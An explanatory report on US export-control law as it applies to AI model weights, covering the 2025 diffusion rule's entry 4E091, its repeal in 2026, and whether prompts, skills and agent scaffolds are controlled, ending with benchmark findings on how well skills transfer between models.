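# Export controls on AI model weights, and whether prompts, skills and scaffolds are controlled too

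## US export controls, and what weights, prompts, skills and scaffolds are

Export controls are laws that require people to get a government licence before they send certain goods, software or information abroad, or share them with a foreign national at home. The United States runs such controls under several statutes. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) lists defence articles, nuclear materials and "dual-use" goods and technology among the things these statutes cover. Dual-use items have civilian uses as well as military or similar ones.

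In January 2025 the US government wrote its first export control on the weights of very large AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine its outputs. In May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule containing this control. An AI agent, which is a model set up to carry out tasks by using tools, also works with prompts, packages of instructions known as skills, and a surrounding program known as a scaffold. These are mostly small files of text and code that anyone who has them can copy across a border in seconds. Whether US law controls them depends on general export rules. Those rules took their present shape in 1996, with machine tools, chemicals and jet engines in mind, and officials have amended them piece by piece since.

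### The statute, the agency and the separate regime for weapons

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the statute behind the controls on civilian and dual-use items. Under it, the President "shall control" the export of items subject to US jurisdiction (50 U.S.C. § 4812). The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines an item as a commodity, software or technology, so this requirement covers a page of instructions for a model only if the page is one of those three things. Congress also made it policy to use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy, and only to the extent necessary for national security or foreign policy.

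The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, exercises this power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

The US Department of State controls exports of weapons and other defence articles and services under the Arms Export Control Act. It does so through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which include the US Munitions List. An item that only the State Department controls is outside the EAR, and its exporter follows the ITAR instead.

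### The licensing chain

BIS has written a guide for exporters into the regulations themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* has steps numbered up to 29, but for most purposes they come down to five questions:

1. Is the thing subject to the EAR?
2. Which entry on the control list describes it, if any?
3. Is there an export, or something that the law treats as one?
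4. Does the destination, the recipient or the use call for a licence?
5. If so, does a licence exception remove the need?

Exporters answer these questions themselves. They may ask BIS to classify an item, and BIS must then do so, but asking is optional. An exporter who misclassifies an item still needs any licence the correct classification requires.

Jurisdiction, the subject of question 1, is very wide. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover all items in the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, and some foreign-made items that contain or derive from controlled US ones. An office chair in Ohio is therefore subject to the EAR, but this means only that BIS has authority over it. A licence requirement has to come from another part of the rules.

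BIS excludes printed books, sheet music and children's picture books from the EAR. It also excludes published software and technology, which generally means that they are available to the public with no restriction on passing them on, and the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Under a note in the same part of the EAR, information that does not meet the definition of "technology" is not subject to the EAR either, which matters more for prompts and skills. Someone whose item is outside the EAR can stop here, except that US persons must still avoid supporting certain weapons programmes and military-intelligence activities, whatever they are sending.

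The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Commerce Control List, on which every entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains the codes. In 9D004, for example, the 9 is the category, aerospace and propulsion, one of ten. The D is the product group, software; the other groups are equipment (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C) and technology (E). The last three digits show the main reason for the control, and numbers below 100 stand for national security. Paragraph f of this entry, which is typical in its detail, covers software "specially designed" to design the internal cooling passages of blades, vanes and tip shrouds for aircraft gas-turbine engines, according to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text of the list. In January 2025, BIS created entry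 4E091 for model weights. The 4 is the category for computers, and the E means that BIS listed weights as technology, not software.

Many items that are subject to the EAR match no entry on the list. They fall into a class called EAR99, which BIS describes as a "basket". An exporter of an EAR99 item may skip the table of countries, which applies only to listed items, but must still check who will receive the item and what it will be used for.

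Sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner, including by transmitting a file, is an export. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and changing its user or use within one foreign country is an in-country transfer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* describes a deemed export as sharing or releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Source code is a program in the form that people write and read. Releasing object code, the form that a machine runs, is not a deemed export. The law treats a deemed export as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States.

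A release happens when a foreign person inspects something and the inspection reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange such material in speech or writing. A foreign engineer who reads controlled design rules on a colleague's screen may therefore receive an export, even though nothing has left the building. Sending unclassified technology or software abroad does not legally count as an export if the sender keeps it encrypted from end to end to a set standard and does not deliberately store it in one of a listed group of countries.

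For a listed item, the exporter then checks the entry's reasons for control against the Country Chart, a table with countries down the side and reasons across the top. An X in the matching cell means that the export needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the example of a firm that wants to send an item worth $10,000 to Chad. The item falls under a fictional entry, 2A000, in a paragraph that BIS controls for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. Chad has an X in the national security column that the entry cites, but none in the anti-terrorism column. One X is enough, so the firm needs a licence unless an exception applies. The entry allows an exception for low-value shipments, but only up to $5,000, so this shipment doesn't qualify. It also allows an exception for shipments to certain countries, and the firm must check the conditions to see whether it applies.

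The EAR also restrict exports by recipient and use, in addition to the restrictions in the chart. They contain ten "general prohibitions". The first three depend on the control list and the item's destination. The other seven apply in principle to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. They forbid dealings that would breach an order denying someone export privileges, exports to prohibited users or for prohibited uses, exports to embargoed countries, and proceeding with a transaction while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. If nothing about an order looks odd, the Bureau of Industry and Security allows a seller to rely on what the customer has told it. If there are "red flags", such as a customer ordering equipment it seems to have no need for, the seller has to inquire, and it may not protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask.

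BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a stated transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and does not make them public. A company can therefore be subject to a licence requirement that others can't find in the regulations.

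The last step is to check for a licence exception. An exception authorises a class of exports that would otherwise need a licence, subject to conditions about the item, the country, the user and the use. An exporter may start with the broadest exception and work down. Several of the general prohibitions, including the one on denial orders, have no exceptions. If no exception fits, the exporter must apply for a licence or drop the export.

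### Weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 control, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, describes an AI model as a program that performs a series of mathematical operations on whatever the user enters. Developers first design the arrangement of these operations, called the architecture, and write it as computer code. At this stage the program's outputs are largely meaningless. The developers then train the program by feeding it large quantities of data while an algorithm measures the quality of the outputs and adjusts the weights, which are numbers that determine how much each operation counts.

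After training, a model's weights are stored in one or more files as long arrays of numbers, which people can't read the way they read a program or a manual. A hundred billion weights at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on a government order about a model made by the AI company Anthropic, points out that the weights and the architecture together are the entire working model. Someone who has both, and enough computing hardware, can run it without the developer's servers or consent.

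BIS said it singled out the weights because basic architectures and supporting code are often already public, or outsiders can reconstruct them with much less effort than it takes to train new weights. This reasoning compares weights with the code needed to run a model, so it has little bearing on expert instructions that a firm writes afterwards and keeps private.

### Prompts

A prompt is text that someone gives a model to direct what it does. It may be one line typed into a chat window, or a document of many pages that a firm sends with every request and the user doesn't see. A prompt for reviewing leases might tell the model to read the lease clause by clause, quote any wording that makes the tenant's liability unlimited, and propose a replacement.

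Such a prompt reads like a memo to a junior colleague, and a person could follow it. The model receives it as input along with any documents the user supplies, and its output depends on all of this. The same prompt can give different results on different models, or when run twice on the same model.

### Skills

A skill is a reusable package that an agent loads when it meets a certain kind of task. Several agent products can use the same open format. In Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder that must contain one file, named SKILL.md, and may contain anything else. A skill for designing turbine blades might look like this:

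```
turbine-blade-cooling/
├── SKILL.md                  name, description, instructions
├── scripts/
│   └── wall_temperature.py   code that the agent can run
├── references/
│   └── passage-design.md     design rules that the agent can read
└── assets/
    └── alloy-data.csv        data and templates
```

SKILL.md starts with a block of labelled fields. The two required fields are a name of at most 64 characters, which must match the folder's name, and a description of what the skill does and when the agent should use it, in at most 1,024 characters. The instructions follow in ordinary prose, with no required format. An optional field gives the skill's copyright licence. There is no field for an export classification, though a firm could record one in the free-form metadata.

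Agents load a skill in stages. When an agent starts up, it loads only each skill's name and description, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). If a task seems to match a skill, the agent loads the body of that skill's SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files only when it needs them. At roughly four characters per token, 5,000 tokens of English take up about 20 kilobytes, or a ten-millionth of the size of the 200-gigabyte model above.

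The Awesome Copilot guide, written for GitHub's coding assistant, sorts the files in a skill's folder by whether their contents reach the model. The model reads reference documents when the instructions point to them. Scripts are for a computer to execute. Templates and images in the assets folder may go straight into the finished work without the model reading them. One skill can therefore contain an essay, a program and a table of data. Export law has separate categories for software and technology, so whoever classifies the folder must decide whether to treat it as one item or several.

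### Scaffolds

A model on its own takes in text and returns text. It cannot open a file, run a test or remember last week's work. The scaffold, also called a harness or agent code, is the ordinary program that lets it do these things. Stripped down, it is a loop:

```
record = standing prompt + skill descriptions + saved notes + task
repeat:
    reply = model(record)
    if reply requests a tool:
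        result = run the tool
        record = record + reply + result
    else:
        save notes and return the reply
```

Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The scaffold sends the record to the model, which replies with a request to open a certain file. The scaffold opens the file, adds its contents to the record and calls the model again. The model replies with an edit, and on the next round it requests a run of the tests. The tests fail, so the scaffold adds the error message to the record, and the loop continues until the model replies without requesting a tool. The saved notes are the memory, which the scaffold writes to disk and puts back into the record next time. A real scaffold has more features, such as limits on what the agent may touch, ways to shorten a record that has grown too long, and ways to run several agents at once. The weights can be somewhere else, since the line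 that calls the model often sends the record over the internet to the company that hosts the model.

Prompts, skills and scaffolds overlap. Once an agent has loaded a skill, the instructions in SKILL.md are part of the model's input, just as a prompt is. A programmer can also paste a prompt into a scaffold's source code as a string. The same English text may therefore be exported as a document, as part of a skill or inside software, and the exporter can often choose which.

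### Four files at one firm

A hypothetical US engineering firm has never published any of the four files below. It has an office abroad and employs some foreign nationals in the US, so it may make both ordinary and deemed exports.

One file is a contract-review prompt, a few pages of English on how to read a supplier's contract, which clauses to query and what wording the firm prefers. It contains no code or engineering. Is it an item under the EAR, or is it information that the EAR do not regulate?

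Another is a skill for designing cooled gas-turbine blades for aircraft engines. The gas that drives these blades can be hotter than the melting point of their metal, so manufacturers build narrow passages into them and blow cooler air through. The firm's skill contains a written design procedure, reference files with rules its engineers worked out over years, and scripts that calculate temperatures in the metal. Entry 9D004.f clearly concerns the same subject. Does it cover the scripts? Do the written rules count as controlled technology, and would they still if the firm deleted the scripts and sent only the text?

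The firm also has a skill for testing software security. It contains instructions for an agent to search a program for weaknesses and confirm that an attacker could use them, along with scripts that send the program faulty input and record what happens. The firm runs the skill only against systems whose owners have agreed, but an intruder could use the same steps. Do governments' control-list entries for hacking tools cover it?

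The fourth file is a general coding-agent scaffold, a loop like the one above with tools for editing files and running tests. It has no particular connection with engines, weapons or break-ins, and the firm's programmers use it for everything. Does any entry on the list cover such a program? If not, who is the firm still barred from sending it to?

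## The January 2025 control on model weights and its repeal

The first US export control on model weights was part of a larger rule that mostly concerned chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published this rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, on 15 January 2025, near the end of the Biden administration. Lawyers call it the diffusion rule. It was an interim final rule, so it took legal effect on 13 January and BIS invited public comments afterwards. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to start complying.

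The rule required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but the terms depended on the destination. Companies from 18 allies could generally get chips under a licence exception. BIS would apply a presumption of refusal to licences for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, which the regulations call Country Group D:5. Each remaining country had an allocation for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's computing power. The main threshold for a controlled chip was 4,800 units, so an allocation would have covered about 165,000 chips that only just met the threshold, or fewer faster ones. Data-centre operators that BIS had vetted could have more.

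BIS meant the controls on chips and weights to work together. The chip controls would limit where anyone could train a very large model, and the control on weights would limit who could obtain one already trained.

### What the entry covered

The list entry for weights, 4E091, had the heading: "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations.'" The entry itself defined the words in inner quotation marks.

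The entry defined "parameters" as any values learned during training, such as weights and biases (a bias is a number that the model adds to the result of a calculation), and said they are also known as model weights. The definition set no minimum size. It also did not require a file to contain all of a model's weights, which matters for some of the border cases below.

"Operations" meant the mathematical operations used in pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) and in any later training, such as fine-tuning. Collecting and curating the data did not count.

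The entry included a small example of how to count. Take a layer of a network with N weights. To run one piece of training data forward through the layer, a computer does one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. To work backwards and find out how each weight should change, it does another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations. Developers use the same formula as a rough estimate for whole language models, with D as the number of tokens. A model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold at

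```
D = 10²⁶ / (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens
```

or about 17 trillion tokens.

Later training counted toward the threshold, so a developer could not stay under it by splitting the work into stages. If a developer pre-trained a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tuned it with 10²⁵ more, the total was 1.05 × 10²⁶, and the entry covered the fine-tuned weights but not a copy saved before the fine-tuning.

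Another rule covered training data generated by a different model. Developers often train a model partly on the output of a stronger one, which can transfer much of the stronger model's ability at low cost. If more than ten percent of the new model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the new model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train it as well.

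Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and 30 percent of these use unpublished text from a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Writing the text took 10²⁴ operations. The company's total is 2 × 10²⁵ + 10²⁴ + 2 × 10²⁶ = 2.21 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. If the text came from a model with published weights, the total would be 2.1 × 10²⁵. If several closed models supplied the data, the developer counted only the training of the largest, and did not count any operation twice.

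### Who needed a licence

Exporting covered weights to any destination, including Canada and the United Kingdom, required a licence. BIS gave regional stability as its main reason for the control and anti-terrorism as another.

One licence exception was available, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. Its main condition was that the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, be headquartered in the United States or one of these 18 places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland were not on the list. A qualifying recipient could be located anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, so a German company could have received weights at a site in Brazil.

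The facility receiving the weights also had to meet security standards. The operator had to store the weights on devices that no other organisation used, vet staff who had unescorted access, and limit how fast data could leave through any interface to the weights. If an interface's normal data rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined programming interface. BIS gave operators until 15 January 2026 to meet these standards.

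BIS would presume approval of licence applications for the listed destinations, but would presume refusal if the end user or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside them.

The rule was much less strict about access by foreign staff. BIS waived the licence requirement for deemed exports when the foreign recipient was a permanent regular employee of a company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18. A US laboratory could therefore have let a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights in California, but it would have needed a licence to send the same file to a company in Shanghai, and would probably not have got one.

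### Foreign models and cloud firms

The EAR reach some foreign-made goods through foreign direct product rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added one for weights. The rule applied to any model that met 4E091 and came from a plant outside the United States, if the plant or a "major component" of it was subject to the EAR and fell under one of the entries for advanced chips and computers. BIS treated the chips and servers in a data centre as major components of a plant. It said that training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations required advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made directly with US technology. The rule would therefore have reached most of the world's largest models.

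If a French developer had trained a model in France with 3 × 10²⁶ operations on such chips and kept the weights private, for example, the weights would have been subject to the EAR even though no American had taken part. The developer could have sent them to its own subsidiary in Brazil under the licence exception, if the site was secure enough. To send them to a Brazilian customer, it would have needed a US licence, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. BIS also specified that a foreign model remained covered after someone fine-tuned it or quantized it (stored each weight with fewer digits to make the file smaller), even if they did so on uncontrolled hardware.

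BIS gave cloud companies a warning instead of a prohibition. Suppose a US provider rents out its machines to train a model for the American subsidiary of a company headquartered in India. When the provider hands over the finished weights, both parties are in the United States, so nobody has exported anything yet. But the subsidiary can then send the weights to its parent. BIS therefore added a red flag to its published list, covering help with training any 4E091 model for a customer that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the listed countries. The provider was to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. BIS warned that if the weights then left the country without a licence, the provider would have aided and abetted a violation.

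### Published weights and the matching level

4E091 did not cover published weights. It also excluded some unpublished weights, and which ones depended on how good the best published model was.

The entry used what can be called the matching level, the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one with the most efficient published methods. Capability was judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. The entry did not control closed models trained with fewer operations than the matching level. It also did not control models derived from a published one, unless the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 25 percent of the matching level.

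The first of these figures is 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the rule's entry but 2 × 10²⁵ in its preamble, where BIS explains its reasons. The entry has legal force, and 2.5 × 10²⁵ is exactly a quarter of the 10²⁶ threshold, so the preamble's figure is probably a mistake or rounded.

The conditions fit together as follows:

```
T = all operations used to train the model
E = operations added to a published model
M = matching level

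4E091 covered an unpublished model if
    T ≥ 10²⁶  and  T ≥ M

and, where the model derived from a published one, only if also
    E > 2.5 × 10²⁵  and  E > 0.25 × M
```

The results for two possible matching levels are:

| Matching level (M) | 25% of M | Extra training allowed on a published model | Closed models free below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ |

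With a matching level of 4 × 10²⁵ operations, the allowance would seldom have mattered. A company that added 3 × 10²⁵ operations to a published model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ would have exceeded the allowance, but the total of 7 × 10²⁵ would still have been under the 10²⁶ threshold, so the entry would not have covered the model. The allowance would have mattered for a published model trained inefficiently, say with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Another 2.2 × 10²⁵ would have brought the total to 1.12 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold but within the entry's allowance, so the entry would not have controlled the model. But under the figure in the preamble, the model would have needed a licence.

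With a matching level of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, someone who started from a published model of that size could have added 5 × 10²⁵ operations freely, but adding 6 × 10²⁵ would have made the new weights subject to control. A company that added 10²⁶ operations to a published model of 5 × 10²⁵ would have gone well past the allowance, but the new model would still have been uncontrolled because its total of 1.5 × 10²⁶ was below the matching level.

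The matching level could rise but not fall. BIS specified that it should not decrease when better algorithms made training more efficient, so that exporters could rely on it. The control would have loosened each time someone published a model more capable than any published before, whoever the publisher was. A Chinese company could have freed closed American models from the licence requirement by putting a strong enough model on the internet. BIS accepted this because nobody would have a reason to steal or divert a closed model weaker than one they could download.

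To claim the exclusion for closed models, an exporter had to rely on any available guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or else ask BIS to classify the model. It could not use its own estimate of the matching level.

### Why BIS chose weights

BIS argued that the parts of a model that outsiders can obtain or reverse engineer, such as its architecture and "ancillary code", are useless to an adversary without the weights. To train its own weights, the adversary would need thousands of advanced chips for several months, and the chip controls were meant to stop it from getting them. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy and send them with an ordinary computer, and BIS thought that after a single leak it would be difficult to stop further copies from spreading. A terrorist organisation that obtained the weights could have permanent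 access to all the model's capabilities.

The Bureau of Industry and Security used training computation as a proxy for a model's capabilities. It cited research showing that, for a given architecture, performance improves with more computation, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because a control on weights from smaller training runs would not have worked, since those weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models. At the time, it knew of no published model above the threshold. It judged that, for the moment, the benefits of open weights to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks.

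BIS placed no new restriction on hosted access, meaning the use of a model that stays on its provider's servers. The rule did not stop a customer in a country that could not receive the weights from using the model through an app or API. BIS wanted people around the world to benefit from the models while the weights stayed in secure places. It also noted that providers build in safeguards against dangerous requests, and that these are easier to remove for someone who has the weights.

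The argument about ancillary code holds for code that works with only one model, but many prompts, skills and scaffolds work with several. A foreign user who cannot get the weights of the best American model may still have a published model, or hosted access to the American one, and can load the same skill into either. How much the skill then helps is an empirical question that BIS did not discuss.

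### Border cases

BIS never enforced 4E091, so no enforcement case settles how far "any value learned during training" extends. Applying the wording to some awkward cases is still useful, because the same cases would arise under a future control on weights.

#### An adapter shipped on its own

Developers often fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. In a common method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), they train a small set of additional numbers, the adapter, which changes the model's behaviour when loaded with the original weights. For example, one table of weights in a large model might have 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million numbers. A typical adapter for it could consist of two tables, one of 10,000 by 8 and the other of 8 by 10,000. Multiplying them gives a table of the original size, which the computer adds to the original. The adapter has only 160,000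 numbers, 0.16% as many as the table it modifies.

Suppose a US company sent abroad an adapter, small enough to email, for a closed model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The adapter's numbers are learned during fine-tuning, which the entry counted as training. If "the model" means the original together with the adapter, those numbers are also parameters of a model above the threshold, and the company would have needed a licence to export them.

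It could reply that the adapter does nothing by itself, that training it took a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations, and that BIS was worried about people who obtain a complete working model. This fairly describes BIS's purpose, but the text doesn't require a complete set of weights. If it did, an exporter could avoid needing a licence by sending the weights in two halves. The literal reading therefore seems better, although an adapter is added to the original weights rather than taken from them, and BIS might have agreed to treat it differently if a company had asked.

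Adapters for published models were almost never controlled. By the formula above, fine-tuning a model of a trillion weights on a billion tokens takes at most about 6 × 10²¹ operations, and the smallest possible allowance was roughly 4,000 times that.

#### A learned soft prompt

A model first converts each token of its input into a long list of numbers. In soft prompting, developers leave the weights unchanged and train extra lists, which are placed in front of the user's input to make the model perform better at a certain task. These lists need not correspond to any words. A soft prompt of 20 lists, each with 8,192 numbers, contains 163,840 numbers, about as many as the adapter just described.

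4E091 probably covered a soft prompt for a closed model above the threshold, but an exporter would have had a reasonable argument against it. Training produced every number in a soft prompt, so it fits the definition of parameters better than any ordinary prompt does. However, it goes in with the input and leaves the model's own weights unchanged, and the wording of the control does not quite settle whether that excludes it. The heading has parameters "for" a model, which could include numbers made to be used with it. The notes on exclusions have parameters "of" a model, and the definition equates parameters with model weights, both of which suggest something inside the model.

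#### Prompt text tuned by an optimiser

Other developers use a program to improve a prompt written in ordinary language. The program tries many versions, scores the model's answers on a set of test tasks, and keeps the version that does best. The entry described training as pre-training and later steps such as fine-tuning, with both forward and backward passes through the network. An optimiser that only runs the model and compares scores might be said to learn the wording, but it does not fit this description of training, and it leaves the model unchanged.

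Some optimisers come closer to training because they run backward passes to estimate which change of word would help most, and then swap the word. The result is still text that a person could have typed. If 4E091 had covered it, the law would have treated two identical prompts differently depending on how they were produced, and a customs officer or an auditor could not have told them apart. The better view is that the entry did not cover optimised text, whether or not the optimiser used backward passes.

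#### An agent's memory

An agent's saved notes, such as a reminder that a certain customer wants reports in Spanish, are learned only in the everyday sense. They were not parameters under the definition, because no training takes place when the scaffold writes them to disk. Many memory stores also contain lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each note and help the agent find it again. These were not parameters either, because they are the output of a trained model and training does not adjust them. If an agent instead stored its experience by updating some of its own weights, those updates would have met the definition as values learned during training, whatever the product's makers called them.

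#### Text that a stronger model has written

Suppose a company has the best closed model write thousands of pages of detailed procedures for some technical field. If those pages make up enough of a weaker model's training, the rule on model-written data counts the stronger model's training towards the weaker one's total. If the weaker model only reads the pages as input when it needs them, as an agent does with a skill, no training takes place, so nothing is added to any total. 4E091 did not cover the pages themselves in either case. BIS had considered how ability passes from one model to another, but counted it only where the result was a new set of weights.

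### The four files

4E091 did not cover any of the hypothetical engineering firm's four files, however large the model the firm used them with.

People wrote the contract-review prompt, and it contains no values produced by training. The engineers wrote the rules in the turbine-blade skill, but its scripts may well contain numbers fitted to test results, such as how quickly heat passes into a certain alloy. The skill could also include a small neural network that predicts metal temperatures faster than a full simulation. The network's weights would be parameters under the definition, but training it might take 10¹⁵ operations, a hundred-billionth of the threshold. The same is true of a small model in the security-testing skill that ranks possible weaknesses by how serious they look.

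The coding-agent scaffold resembles what BIS meant by ancillary code. If the firm had put a soft prompt or an adapter for a very large closed model in the same folder, it might have needed a licence for that file. The entry had no provision extending control from that file to the scaffold around it.

So even while 4E091 was part of the regulations, the firm would have had to check other provisions to find out whether it could send its files abroad.

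### The repeal

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it intended to rescind the diffusion rule and would publish a formal notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, instructed its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The objections to the rule were mostly about chips and trade. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the complaint that it "stifled American innovation". Critics had also warned that foreign competitors would supply the countries that could not buy enough American chips.

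The announcement did not amend the EAR, which the diffusion rule had already changed in January. The new text was still in place when the compliance date passed on 15 May. 4E091 still contained a worldwide licence requirement, but the responsible official had told staff not to enforce it. BIS issued three guidance documents along with the announcement, all of them about chips. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS had not specifically addressed the control on weights. BIS also gave no indication whether it would abandon this control or bring it back in another form.

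This lasted eighteen months. A developer who sent weights abroad presumably faced little practical risk, since the government had said publicly that it would not enforce the rule. But officials can withdraw an instruction not to enforce much more easily than they can write a new rule, and a cautious company would have had to consider that before storing its weights in another country.

The control formally ended on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule mainly addresses Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, by adding a licence requirement for chips bound for certain data centres. It also formally rescinds the regulations that implemented the diffusion rule, which it describes as never enforced. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on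 Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) treats this as the formal completion of the May 2025 decision. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) lists 4E091 and several licence exceptions among the provisions that BIS removed. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention the repeal.

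Under an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, BIS now writes "super intelligence" or "SI" where it used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI", so searching the new rule for "artificial intelligence" turns up little. This is only a change of vocabulary. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is the kind of chip that the older rules call an AI chip, and the term does not require anyone to show that a superintelligent system exists.

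According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the diffusion rule. One is a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets exporters send controlled chips and related items to private companies that will develop, produce or store such items. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Certain foreign-made chips that depend on US technology are therefore subject to the EAR wherever they are sent, though other provisions determine whether a particular shipment needs a licence. Both parts concern hardware. The foreign direct product rule for weights applied only to items in 4E091, so without that entry it no longer covers anything.

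BIS is taking comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027 and could still amend it. For now, no entry on the Commerce Control List names model weights. A US developer's unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR, including its limits on recipients and uses. They are classified as EAR99 unless an entry describes them without naming them. The government can also restrict a single company by direct order, and it issued one about an Anthropic model in June 2026.

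## How much capability prompts, skills and scaffolds carry from one model to another

Controlling exports of a file is worthwhile only if the file helps the recipient. Whether a prompt, skill or scaffold helps depends on the model the recipient uses it with. Researchers ran many experiments on this in 2025 and 2026. Some skills nearly doubled a model's score, many made no measurable difference, and some made the model worse.

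By 2023, researchers were already improving models without retraining them. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, saved the programs it wrote as a library of skills and reused them. That year, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that many such improvements raised benchmark scores as much as using five times the training computation would.

### Measuring the gain

The basic measure compares one model with itself on the same tasks. If the model passes 40 tasks in 100 without a skill and 55 with it, the gain is 15 points. To see how much of a gain survives a move to another model, one can compare the moved file with a file made for the new model:

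```
gain            = score with the file − score without it

surviving share = gain from a file made for another model
                  ÷ gain from a file made for this model
```

Some published figures use a measure that makes transfer look more successful. *SkillAdam* (2026) moved skills from GPT-5.5 to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and reports an average "retention ratio" of 81.3%, but this ratio compares the two models' scores rather than how much the skills improved them. If the larger model scored 80 with a skill and the smaller one scored 60 without it, the skill would have a retention ratio of 75% even if it added nothing to the smaller model's score.

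### Skills written by people and by models

The most widely cited test is *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It has 87 tasks in eight fields. Each task comes with a set of skills that people selected or wrote, and an automatic check of the result. The skills contain expertise for a class of problems and are not allowed to contain the answer to the task. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold on every task, three times with the skills and three times without.

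On average, the skills raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), gained the most, rising from 32.7% to 58.4%. In the same scaffold, it beat the closed model GPT-5.5 without skills (51.5%), but not GPT-5.5 with the same skills (67.3%).

The gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smallest in mathematics and operations research, at 9.7. Cybersecurity scores rose 18.9 points, though on only seven tasks. Li and colleagues think skills help most where models saw few specialised procedures in training. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the skills lowered the average score, for example by prescribing a heavy procedure where the model's usual approach worked better.

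In three of the combinations, the agent wrote its own skills before using them to solve the task, and it scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, and sometimes they contained errors stated as fact.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, found much weaker results for skills installable from public collections. They tested 98 software-engineering skills, each on ten requirements in a real code repository, under four combinations of model and scaffold. With the skills, the average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped significantly, two did significant harm, and 92 had no significant effect. The best skill raised the pass rate by 17.7 points, mainly because it led the agent to use a software library that the task called for but the agent otherwise often ignored. The worst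 lowered the pass rate by 17.0 points because agents followed its templates instead of the task's explicit instructions.

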